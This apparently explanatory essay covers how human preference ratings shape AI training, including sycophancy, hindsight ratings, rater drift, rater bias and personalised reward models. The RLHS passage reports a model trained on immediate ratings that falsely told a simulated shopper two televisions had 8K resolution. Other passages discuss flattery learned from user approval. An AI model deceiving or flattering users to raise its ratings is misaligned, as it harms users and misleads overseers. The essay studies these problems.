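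Supporters of GPT-4o kept campaigning for it after OpenAI removed it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is somehow still going") reported that in October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the trained model for others to run. By then, US state officials were pursuing the opposite complaint. In June, 42 state attorneys general had demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy.

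OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced what the company called unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. On that reading, the protesters are the strongest example of users approving of something that harms them.

The posts do not establish this. The protesters were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether GPT-4o had left anyone better or worse off. Someone who calls a chatbot a safe haven may be recovering from a bad year or avoiding their friends, and the post would not show which. The protesters were also few and unusually committed. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study wrote about ten posts each, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

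Warmth and flattery may also be separate. In the experiment that varied tone, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-sounding reply did not significantly change people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends, but a reply that took their side did. Although single replies to imagined quarrels are weak evidence about months of companionship, they suggest that a developer could give users the warmth they miss without the automatic agreement. If so, an expert who disliked both and removed both would be removing harmless warmth along with the flattery.

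OpenAI conceded some of this. It says that the protesters' feedback shaped the personality of later models, and that it is working to reduce unnecessary refusals and answers that users find preachy. The evidence from Sharma, McCain and colleagues counts against trusting users' approval, but they also warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions.

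### Asking after the results are in

Instead of choosing between the user's first reaction and an expert's opinion, developers can ask the user again later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how.

The most developed proposal comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They point out that someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the user more optimistic. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

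rating now = sum over outcomes of (chance the user expects × value to the user)

rating later = sum over outcomes of (actual chance × value to the user)

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the sets on offer has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to the shopper, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the shopper expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the chatbot answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. The shopper therefore prefers the lie when asked immediately, but values it at −1 and prefers the honest answer when asked after unpacking the television.

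Liang and colleagues built a shop of this kind, in which the chatbot could see a table of features that the shopper could not. They scored a purchase −1 if it lacked what the shopper needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable item cost $600 scored 0.75. Another language model played the shopper and supplied the preferences used for training.

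Training on a simulated shopper's immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One model falsely told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the simulated shopper saw the result of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the model correctly said that no television met the shopper's requirement. Versions of the experiment with restaurants and university courses gave similar results.

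The method has an AI model simulate the consequences, because waiting for real purchases would be slow and letting people act on bad medical advice to collect their ratings would be unethical. The simulation can contain mistakes as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the user, since the chatbot then cannot raise its score by making things sound better than they are.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and simulated shoppers, which judge exactly as their designers specify. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied with the models trained on hindsight. But it is much easier to see that a television lacks a feature than to see that advice about a quarrel was bad. Someone who followed flattering advice and never apologized cannot compare the result with the friendship they might have kept, and may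 be just as sure a year later that they were right.

Waiting a long time before asking users for feedback can also introduce bias. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had often used it for months, and much of their satisfaction came from the relationship they felt they had built with it. If that attachment was bad for some of them, training on their long-term satisfaction would have rewarded the model for encouraging it.

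A developer would learn most by asking users later about something specific they have had time to find out, such as whether the code still runs, whether the landlord returned the deposit, or whether they would send the same message again. It would have to ask a random sample, because users who come back on their own are likely to be either pleased or angry. It could then compare each user's later answer with their original thumbs-up or thumbs-down to learn how reliable those ratings are for each kind of question.

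## How training and time change raters' judgments

Raters can reverse a verdict without learning anything new about the answer, because a training course, a long afternoon of rating or months of reading better answers has changed how they judge. A user who withdraws a thumbs-up a month later, by contrast, has usually found out how the advice turned out. The developer wants some of the changes in raters' judgment. For example, a rater who has learned to check doses should give different labels from before. Other changes lead the reward model to learn from labels skewed by the developer's own assumptions or the rater's tiredness.

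### Teaching people how to choose

A developer who trains a model on people's choices has to assume something about how they choose. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, people tend to pick whichever option scores higher, but when they judge a long series of actions, they could be scoring the result or the decisions that led to it. Suppose two AI agents clean up a company's files. One deletes an old folder without a backup and happens to lose nothing, while the other makes a backup first and takes longer. Raters will prefer the first agent if they judge results and the second if they judge decisions. If the developer is wrong about which they are judging, the training software will misinterpret sensible labels.

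In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit the software's assumption about them, whereas researchers usually try to make the assumption more realistic. All participants learned the rules of a computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Their task was to compare short routes through the game. The researchers steered some people towards choosing the route that had earned more points, and others towards the route with less regret, a measure of how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. Control groups chose without steering.

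| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices shift towards point totals? | Did choices shift towards low regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the figures changed people's choices, even though nobody told them to use the figures. Training also worked, but what people learned about regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules tired people out, and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people without this training already tended to judge by regret.

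Rewording the question had less predictable effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards point totals, as intended. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to move people towards expected results moved them significantly towards low regret instead. Developers who reword the question on a rating form should therefore test the new wording.

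Successfully steering people's choices did not always help the software learn. After people learned to compare point totals, the software learned the game's scoring less well from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the rule of comparing totals, because different sets of point values can explain the same choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change only how people express their underlying values, not the values themselves. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the researchers told participants how many points everything was worth and so did not test participants' own values. Chatbot raters are not given point values, and a course that teaches them to prefer thorough answers may help them express a preference they already had or may replace that preference.

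Whether training's influence on raters is a problem depends on what their labels are for. For an analytic question, such as whether a summary contains a false claim, training gives raters a skill, and their verdict still depends on the summary. For a hedonic question, such as which answer they like better, training can determine the verdict. If a company teaches raters to prefer bullet points, their ratings are not evidence that people in general prefer them. One way to distinguish these effects is to have untrained people judge some of the same answers. If the trained raters report more errors and a fact-checker confirms them, training has improved their judgment. If the two groups differ only in which answers they like, training has probably changed the raters' taste.

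### What raters believe about the system

Raters also adjust their labels based on what they think the labels will do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it better norms. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines raters' beliefs about how capable the system is. In its example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who rewards that choice may be training a mediocre driver to drive off the cliff.

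To test whether such beliefs affect labels, the researchers recruited 259 people through Prolific. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious car more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash had about a two-in-three chance of leaning more towards caution than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers analysed only 138 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Because the researchers filtered the data after people had watched the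 videos, the filtering could have made the groups differ in other ways.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should hold whatever belief leads to the best system after training, which need not be the belief that it will act perfectly. In a simplified setting, they prove a limit on the harm that a mistaken belief can do:

loss in performance ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the rater's error about the value of an action, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 point can reduce the total reward for the task by at most 10 points. The proof applies to raters who make no random errors and a system that follows every preference.

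The researchers then simulated an agent that crosses a grid with a goal and two cliff squares and sometimes moves at random. Artificial raters labelled its routes under different assumptions about how often it would move at random. The table shows the agent's average score after training.

| Actual rate of random moves | Raters assume no random moves | Raters assume the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
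| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Assuming that the agent was perfect did no harm when it nearly was, and at 10% it even worked better than assuming the truth. When the agent was clumsy, this assumption was harmful because it taught the agent to walk close to the cliffs.

Chatbots may pose a similar problem, though this experiment did not test them. A short, confident answer about mixing two medicines is useful if the system is almost always right, but if it often errs, an answer that sends the reader to a pharmacist is safer. Raters who overestimate the system could train it to be overconfident. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations and showing them the current model's behaviour between rounds of labelling. Influencing raters this way is legitimate if the samples are representative, but showing them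 only the model's best work would give them a false belief that would affect their labels.

Raters' accurate beliefs about a model also go out of date as the model improves. Raters should then become more willing to choose the confident answer, so the same pair of answers may deserve a different label in June than in January. A developer who sees the label change has to work out whether the rater has kept up with the model or has drifted from the rating standard.

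### Why judgments drift

ISO's standard for testing sensory panels, *Sensory analysis* (ISO 11132, 2021), defines panel drift as a change over time in where a panel rates a constant reference product on the scale. The product has to stay the same because if a soup changes, a different score may be correct. To monitor a panel, its leader can repeat the trial that new panels have to pass or review scores from routine work. Routine scores require no extra tasting, but they are harder to interpret because when tasters disagree about which of two soups is saltier, the soups may be equally salty.

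A panel can pass many of these checks even if its members' scores all drift in the same direction. If all ten tasters start to score saltiness a point lower, they will still agree with one another, tell the soups apart and repeat their scores within the week. The standard excludes comparisons between a panel's results at widely separated times, so a company needs another test to detect this kind of drift.

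Fatigue can change scores within hours, and the standard advises panel leaders to limit the number of samples in a session. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, found a change of this kind among examiners of medical students. The examiners watched videos of student performances between live candidates, and some saw a given video early while others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, examiners gave the same videos an average of 19.9 when they saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late.

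Yeates and colleagues found no trend across all the scores from the exam, including those for live students, so checking routine scores alone would have missed the drift. The direction of drift is also hard to predict. They cite one exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station, another in which scores fell by 0.14%, and a third with no general trend. In those exams, unlike in the video test, the students themselves may have got better or worse.

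What a rater has just seen can also shift their standards. In three earlier experiments, examiners marked a performance lower after strong ones and higher after weak ones. Yeates and colleagues found no such contrast effect in their exam, and suggest that it may depend on factors such as how detailed the marking instructions are. If the effect occurs with AI answers, raters will become stricter as a model improves, because an average answer will look worse among better ones.

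A team's average rating can change even when no individual rater's judgment does. Suppose ten people rate the same answer and average 6.0. If three who gave it a 5 leave and their replacements give it a 7, the average rises to 6.6. A revised guide can cause a similarly sudden change. If a developer tells raters to stop rewarding long answers, for instance, the old and new labels follow different rules, and a reward model trained on both will learn a mixture of the two.

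The answers that raters judge also change as a model trains, and this can affect how much raters agree. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) followed people's labels through ten rounds of training as a simulated two-legged figure learned to stand, walk and run. The work predates current models, but few studies describe the process so closely. In each round, 50 crowd workers judged each of 200 pairs of movements. At first the figure flailed about and people hardly agreed which movement was better, with a kappa of about 0.1. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45.

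Higher agreement among raters did not lead to better training. The researchers compared the crowd's labels with labels from a formula that scored each movement, and measured results on a scale where 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the formula. After the first round, the crowd's labels produced better standing than the formula's (0.66 against 0.54), but after the last round they produced much worse standing (0.61 against 0.96). In the first round, training on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement also produced worse walking than training on randomly chosen pairs (0.56 against 0.87).

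Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a figure that is already close to its target. That is plausible, but the gap opened during a long period of further training after labelling had ended, so the problem may have been in the reward model rather than the labels. In either case, a developer who monitored only for falling agreement would have missed it.

Drift does not always have serious consequences. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports fairly stable marking in mathematics, slightly stricter marking of short English answers, and essay marking that grew stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The net effect changed students' results by less than one scaled score point, on tests whose scores run into the hundreds. The company is paid to score tests, so it has an interest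 in this finding. Drift may also affect a reward model more than an exam total. If raters become stricter about tone and more lenient about accuracy, their average score may stay the same while the model learns to give more weight to tone.

### Catching drift with hidden repeats

England's exam boards check for drift with test items that examiners cannot recognize. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), senior examiners agree marks for a selection of real answers before on-screen marking begins, and most boards mix these "seeds" at random into each examiner's work. If an examiner gives a seed a very different mark, the board may correct their earlier marks and may stop them from marking until they have retrained and passed a check. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the work, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), the same share that Ghafouri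 and colleagues suggested for repeated items in AI labeling.

A seed shows whether a rater meets an agreed standard, so it can expose someone who was too generous from the first day. A hidden repeat, an old answer that returns unannounced, shows whether the rater or team has moved. The developer can plot the repeats on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. Suppose a team rates one hidden answer every week. In a stable period, its weekly averages have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the mean:

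limits = 6.0 ± 3 × 0.2 = 5.4 and 6.6

| Week | Team's average | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | Yes |

The averages climb from the start, but the chart gives no alarm until week four. Its limits are wide to prevent false alarms. If the averages follow a bell curve, a stable team will cross the limits only about once in 370 weeks. A warning line at two standard deviations, or 6.4, would catch the problem in week three, but would also give a false warning about every 22 weeks. The developer could also average the first three weeks. That average is 6.3, and a stable team's three-week average would be this far from 6.0 less than 1% of the time. The rising order alone is weak evidence, because three different readings from a stable team will be in rising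 order one time in six.

An alarm does not identify the cause, but the pattern often gives a clue.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Scores for repeats change during a shift and recover the next day | Shorten sessions |
| Shifting standards | Many raters' scores for repeats move slowly the same way | Recalibrate with reference answers |
| Turnover | The team's average moves, but individuals' scores do not | Have old and new raters judge the same answers |
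| Revised guide | Scores for repeats jump when the guide changes | Relabel a sample of old answers |
| Better answers | Scores for new answers rise, but those for repeats stay level | None, because the rise is real |

A rise in scores can also have more than one cause. If scores rise by 0.8 for new answers and by 0.5 for hidden repeats, the raters have probably become more lenient by about 0.5 and the answers have improved by the remaining 0.3.

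Preference labels need a slightly different chart. A rater who becomes more generous to every answer will still make the same choices, because the generosity applies to both answers in a pair. Choices drift when raters change how much they value one quality over another. To detect this, a developer could repeat pairs in which one answer is longer and the other more accurate, and track how often raters pick the longer one. If raters usually pick the longer answer 60% of the time and give 100 independent labels a week, the limits are about 45% and 75%, so a rise to 70% would not trigger an alarm. With 400 labels, the limits narrow to about 53% and 67%, so the same rise would trigger one.

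The developer must also choose carefully which old answers raters judge again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the way testers select answers for rescoring can create apparent drift or hide real drift. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, and raters correctly judge 90% of the acceptable answers and 90% of the unacceptable ones. They will reject 18% of all answers, and half of those will be acceptable. Suppose the developer then sends back 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers. Raters whose standards haven't changed will accept about 70 of the 100, mostly because they correct earlier mistakes, so they will seem to have become much more lenient.

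Donoghue and Sgammato propose comparing the new ratings with second ratings made for some of the answers at the time of the first scoring. Those second ratings show how often a second rater accepted an answer that the first had rejected. In this example, they would have accepted half, so if raters now also accept half, their judgments have not changed. In simulations, the usual before-and-after comparison was unreliable, while comparisons made separately for each original score detected drift well.

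### Correcting each rater's scores

*“On the same page”?*, a study of general practitioners who examine in clinical assessments, found no evidence that telling examiners how severe or lenient they were reduced the differences in severity between them. The examiners could not judge their own severity accurately, and their estimates became less accurate after the feedback. A developer can instead adjust raters' scores for severity.

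The difficulty is deciding how much to adjust, because a rater who seems generous may have been lucky or unlucky with a few items. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which means correcting only part of the observed difference:

correction = observed difference × B / (B + N / n)

B is the variance between raters' true leanings, N is the variance of the random noise in a single rating, and n is the number of items the rater has scored. Suppose B is 0.5, N is 4, and a rater scores 10 items an average of 1.0 above other raters. The correction is 1.0 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 4/10), or 0.56, so the developer subtracts 0.56 from this rater's scores instead of the full 1.0. After two items, the correction would be 0.2, because a difference of 1.0 could easily be chance. After 100 items, it would be 0.93.

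Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this idea to reward models. People use a scale from 0 to 100 differently: some start high, and some spread their scores widely. For each rater, the method fits a line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

The method then shrinks each person's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The reward model does not change. Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset by predicting ratings that were not used to fit the lines.

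| Method | Typical error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Fitting a separate line for each person, with shrinkage, cut the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Most of the gain came from treating people separately, but the remaining 23-point error is large. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the gain was 7.55%, so people's habits seem to have been fairly stable while the data was collected.

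The method needs at least five ratings from each person, and with about three it did worse than using one line for everyone. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. The method pulls its predictions for people with few ratings and unusual views towards the majority, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when their views matter to the decision. The results also varied with the underlying model. In a related test that grouped ratings by prompt instead of by rater, the error more than doubled for two of four models.

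PEBS does not help a reward model pick the better of two answers. It adjusts scores along a line with a positive slope, which keeps answers in the same order, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. The correction matters when training uses the size of a score, or when a developer combines ratings from people who use the scale differently.

A low offset can also reflect either a habit of scoring low or a low opinion of the answers. One person may give 50 to answers they like, while another gives 50 to answers they think are bad. Raj reports that differences in slope on PRISM come mainly from differences in people's values, not from noise in their ratings. Using each person's line to predict their ratings preserves those differences, but subtracting a person's offset to get a neutral score would remove criticism along with habit.

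PEBS also gives each rater one fixed line, which will go wrong if the rater drifts. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, offers a way to track a moving rater. Earlier research on exams had found that some raters stay stable while others change gradually. Uto's model therefore assumes that a rater's severity in each period is close to what it was in the period before:

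severity now = severity in the previous period + a random step

The model estimates how much each rater's severity typically shifts from one period to the next. If the shifts are small, last week's ratings help to estimate this week's severity, and one odd day changes the estimate only slightly. A rater with large shifts needs more frequent checks. For AI work, the estimates would be more reliable if raters sometimes scored the same answer again without being told, because otherwise a rater's rising scores could reflect either growing leniency or better answers.

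### When users' tastes change

If a trained rater starts to describe the same answer differently over time, the developer should correct the drift. But a change in users' judgments may tell the developer that their preferences have changed. For example, if a soup company's regular customers find its soup too salty after a year of eating less salt, the company should change the recipe. Developers should therefore give older labels about taste less weight, while a label that marks a medication dose as wrong stays valid for as long as the medical advice does.

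Users are harder to monitor than trained raters because they choose their own questions. A developer can keep two old models unchanged and occasionally ask users to choose between an answer from each. Suppose users choose the chattier of the two 60% of the time in January and 52% in July, with 2,500 comparisons in each month. That difference is far too large to be chance, and the models are the same, so the users or their questions must have changed.

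The developer would then have to check whether the people answering had changed. If 80% of a chatbot's existing users approve of it but only 60% of newcomers do, overall approval falls to 76% once newcomers make up a fifth of users, even though nobody has changed their mind. Following the same people from January to July would show whether their tastes had changed, but it would still miss people who left because they disliked the product.

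A product can also cause a real change in its users' tastes. Guinard suspected that Californians liked rancid olive oil because they had got used to it. People who spend a year with a chatbot that always agrees with them may likewise come to find ordinary disagreement rude. They would then approve of the chatbot for satisfying a taste it had created. To measure this effect, a developer could randomly assign users to a more or less agreeable version for several months, then ask both groups to judge the same pairs of answers.

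## Who should decide what counts as a better answer?

An experiment can show that a chatbot has changed its users' tastes, but not whether developers should train on the old tastes or the new ones. Someone has to decide that, and developers often do so without noticing when they choose which kind of rater to use. Trained raters apply someone else's guide. If the guide favors answers that send people to a doctor, a hundred well-calibrated raters will favor those answers too, and their high agreement (kappa) will show only that they understood what the guide's author wanted.

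Sensory panels mostly avoid this question, because the panel leader defines "sour" for the tasters but does not tell them whether a sour soup is better. Guides for AI raters usually define the terms and say which answers are better. A company can also set the standard through hiring. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. For some early data, Anthropic largely let crowd workers use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", which left the decision to whoever signed up for the work rather than to its researchers.

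### The room that rules leave

Even a detailed guide leaves raters with choices. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of discretion from law, where judges must apply broad principles to cases that nobody foresaw. They define an annotator's discretion as the latitude to decide which answer is better under a set of principles. To measure it, they check which of two answers better fits each principle separately. The table illustrates the three possible results with their examples.

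| Result | Example | Room for the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | In an emergency, "911" is more useful than advice to call the emergency number, and no principle counts against it | None |
| Conflict | "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" defers to experts | To choose which principle matters more |
| Indifference | No principle favours either answer | Complete |

The researchers applied 21 principles to two public sets of safety labels, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and an annotator's choices in those pairs reveal priorities that may not appear in any guide. If "be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict in 100 pairs and the annotator sides with "avoid harm" in 70, that principle scores about 0.85 higher under the Bradley–Terry rule. Anthropic's annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories,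 racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness or free speech, as expected, since their task was to pick the less harmful answer.

Where the principles had a consensus, annotators also went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the general labels of the other set. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the principles came from another project and were not the annotators' instructions. An AI model, GPT-4o, decided which answer fitted each principle, and it may have been wrong. Some of the annotators' choices were also probably slips. If annotators picked the answer they favoured only 80% of the time, as the users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* seemed to, 20% of their labels would contradict a consensus they fully accepted.

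The study gives better evidence about what happens to annotators' priorities once their labels are used for training. The researchers ranked the principles by how much weight each judge gave them, then counted the pairs that two judges ranked in opposite order. Reward models trained on the human labels differed from the annotators on 14% to 21% of pairs. Two small chatbots trained with those reward models differed on 44% to 71%, about as much as before the training. The researchers asked the chatbots to choose between answers, which may not reflect how they write. Still, a developer who controls the guide and the raters cannot assume that the finished chatbot has the same priorities.

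### OpenAI's written standard

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers who build products on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

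OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that dozens have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can comment, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response, but outsiders do not vote. The company argues that more intelligent models will still need such a document. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it does not show which trade-offs between values to make.

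OpenAI does not present its Model Spec as a full account of its training, so readers cannot tell how closely the company's guides for raters follow it. But because the Spec is public, outsiders can check whether a behaviour is intended and object to a particular sentence, which they cannot do with a private rating guide.

The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives users more say over style but keeps a firmer default for objectivity. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance so that models can adapt to what people prefer. A user can still ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not provide one just because it guesses that the user would like it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against models optimizing for immediate approval or privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email,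 the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

Someone still has to decide what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut back the Spec's passages on loving humanity and being curious as if they were style guidance, when they concern the model's values. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. If that is right, the Spec leaves the most discretion where principles conflict, which is where a written standard would be most useful.

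### When users want different things

A developer who prefers to let users decide has to choose which users, because users disagree. Food companies often handle disagreement by sorting consumers into clusters of people who like and dislike the same products. In this invented example, four people rate three coffees from 1 to 9.

| Consumer | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 4 |
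| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Judged by their averages, the three coffees are equally mediocre. To find the clusters, an analyst first subtracts each person's average from their scores, which removes differences in how generously people score. Ana's scores become +2, 0 and −2, and so do Ben's, although Ben scores everything two points lower. Cara's and Dev's both become −2, 0 and +2. Software then groups the people whose adjusted scores are closest. The company can sell the mild coffee to people like Ana and Ben, who give it 7 on average, and the strong one to people like Cara and Dev, who give it 8. Preference mapping can then show which flavours each cluster likes.

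Real ratings are less tidy. Clustering software will find groups even in random numbers, so the analyst should check that the same clusters appear among new consumers. The company also has to choose how many clusters to serve, and people whose tastes fit none of them will still get a product made for someone else.

A chatbot trained on a single reward does not tailor its answers to different clusters of users. Suppose 60% of users want short answers to a type of question and 40% want long ones. If everyone labels honestly, the Bradley–Terry rule scores the short answer about 0.4 higher, which accurately records the split. But a chatbot trained to get the highest score will give the short answer every time.

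| Policy | Satisfied among the 60% | Satisfied among the 40% | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Always long | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Short 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Each user's preferred length | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Answering at random in proportion to demand spreads the dissatisfaction more evenly but creates more of it. A medium-length answer might please nobody.

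An expert panel's choice of length could depend on its guide. If the guide favours concise answers, perhaps 95% of the panel's labels will go to the short one, and the gap in scores will be 2.9 instead of 0.4. If the guide favours thorough answers, the same experts will choose the long one and satisfy only the minority who prefer it. Expertise does help if one answer leaves out something important, such as a warning about a medicine.

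Often the simplest solution is for users to say what they want. OpenAI treats tone, depth and format as defaults that users can change. Stating a preference works for length, but people cannot always explain why they prefer one answer to another.

### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a reward model that learns such tastes from choices. It gives every answer scores on a set of features that are the same for everyone, and each user has personal weights:

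reward for a user = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + ...

Suppose the features are brevity and use of examples. Answer A scores 3 for brevity and 1 for examples, and answer B scores 1 and 2. For a user with weights of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on examples, A's reward is 3.5 and B's is 2, so the model predicts an 82% chance that this user will choose A. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1, the rewards are −0.5 and 1.5, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 12%.

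In preference mapping, a panel names and scores the attributes, whereas here the software learns the features from many raters' choices without anyone having to name them. Each label must carry an anonymous identifier so that the software can group labels by rater. For a new user, the software keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes a few dozen comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on artificial raters, who chose between answers based on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. When the 120 raters used for training had similar priorities, personal weights brought little benefit to two of three new users. When the raters had opposing priorities, an ordinary reward model did no better than chance, while the personalised one remained about as accurate as before.

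The researchers also used the model to pick the best of 40 answers, this time for artificial users who cared about simple features such as length and the number of adjectives. After 30 comparisons, its choice suited the user better than the ordinary model's 66% of the time, excluding ties. Real users would probably need more comparisons, because the artificial ones never contradicted themselves.

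Personal weights also remove a protection that averaging provides. Suppose one user in ten puts a weight of 2 on agreement and the others put no weight on it. A shared model would use the average weight of 0.2 and flatter everyone slightly, while a personalised model would apply the full 2 to the users who most like flattery. In the test with opposing priorities, a quarter of the artificial rater types marked answers down for being truthful, and the method is designed to learn such preferences as readily as any others. Barreto and colleagues included these raters only to illustrate disagreement. They warn of sycophancy and echo chambers, and say that a real system should restrict the features or the weights.

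As a safeguard, they also suggest using the personalised model only to choose among answers the chatbot has already written. If all of these are accurate and ethical, the user's weights will mostly affect style. But advice can flatter someone without being false, for example by leaving out the other person's side of a quarrel. A developer could let the weights on length and tone vary between users while fixing the weight on agreement, though it would first have to work out which of the unnamed features measures agreement. Without a fixed weight on agreement, the model would infer from people's choices what slant they want, which OpenAI's Spec rules out.

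### Who takes part in rating

Most users never rate anything, so even a developer who wants to follow users' preferences relies on a sample. To get a broader sample for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. All of them spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

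The models are now old, but their rankings show how much the choice of raters can matter. One model ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, another seven places lower in Asia, and a third seven places higher in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from only 100 people were noisy, so some of this is chance. People in different places also asked about different things.

The researchers then let random groups of participants choose one model for everybody. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, and all-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Such losses might not show up in overall averages. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans served Americans as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but served non-white Americans worse. No model was a majority choice. The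 most popular one among Americans won 45% of the time when shown beside three others, compared with the 25% expected from random picks.

Balancing raters by country would not solve the problem if people within each country disagree. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that differed in their values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. In all five countries, average scores lay near the middle, with many people on each side.

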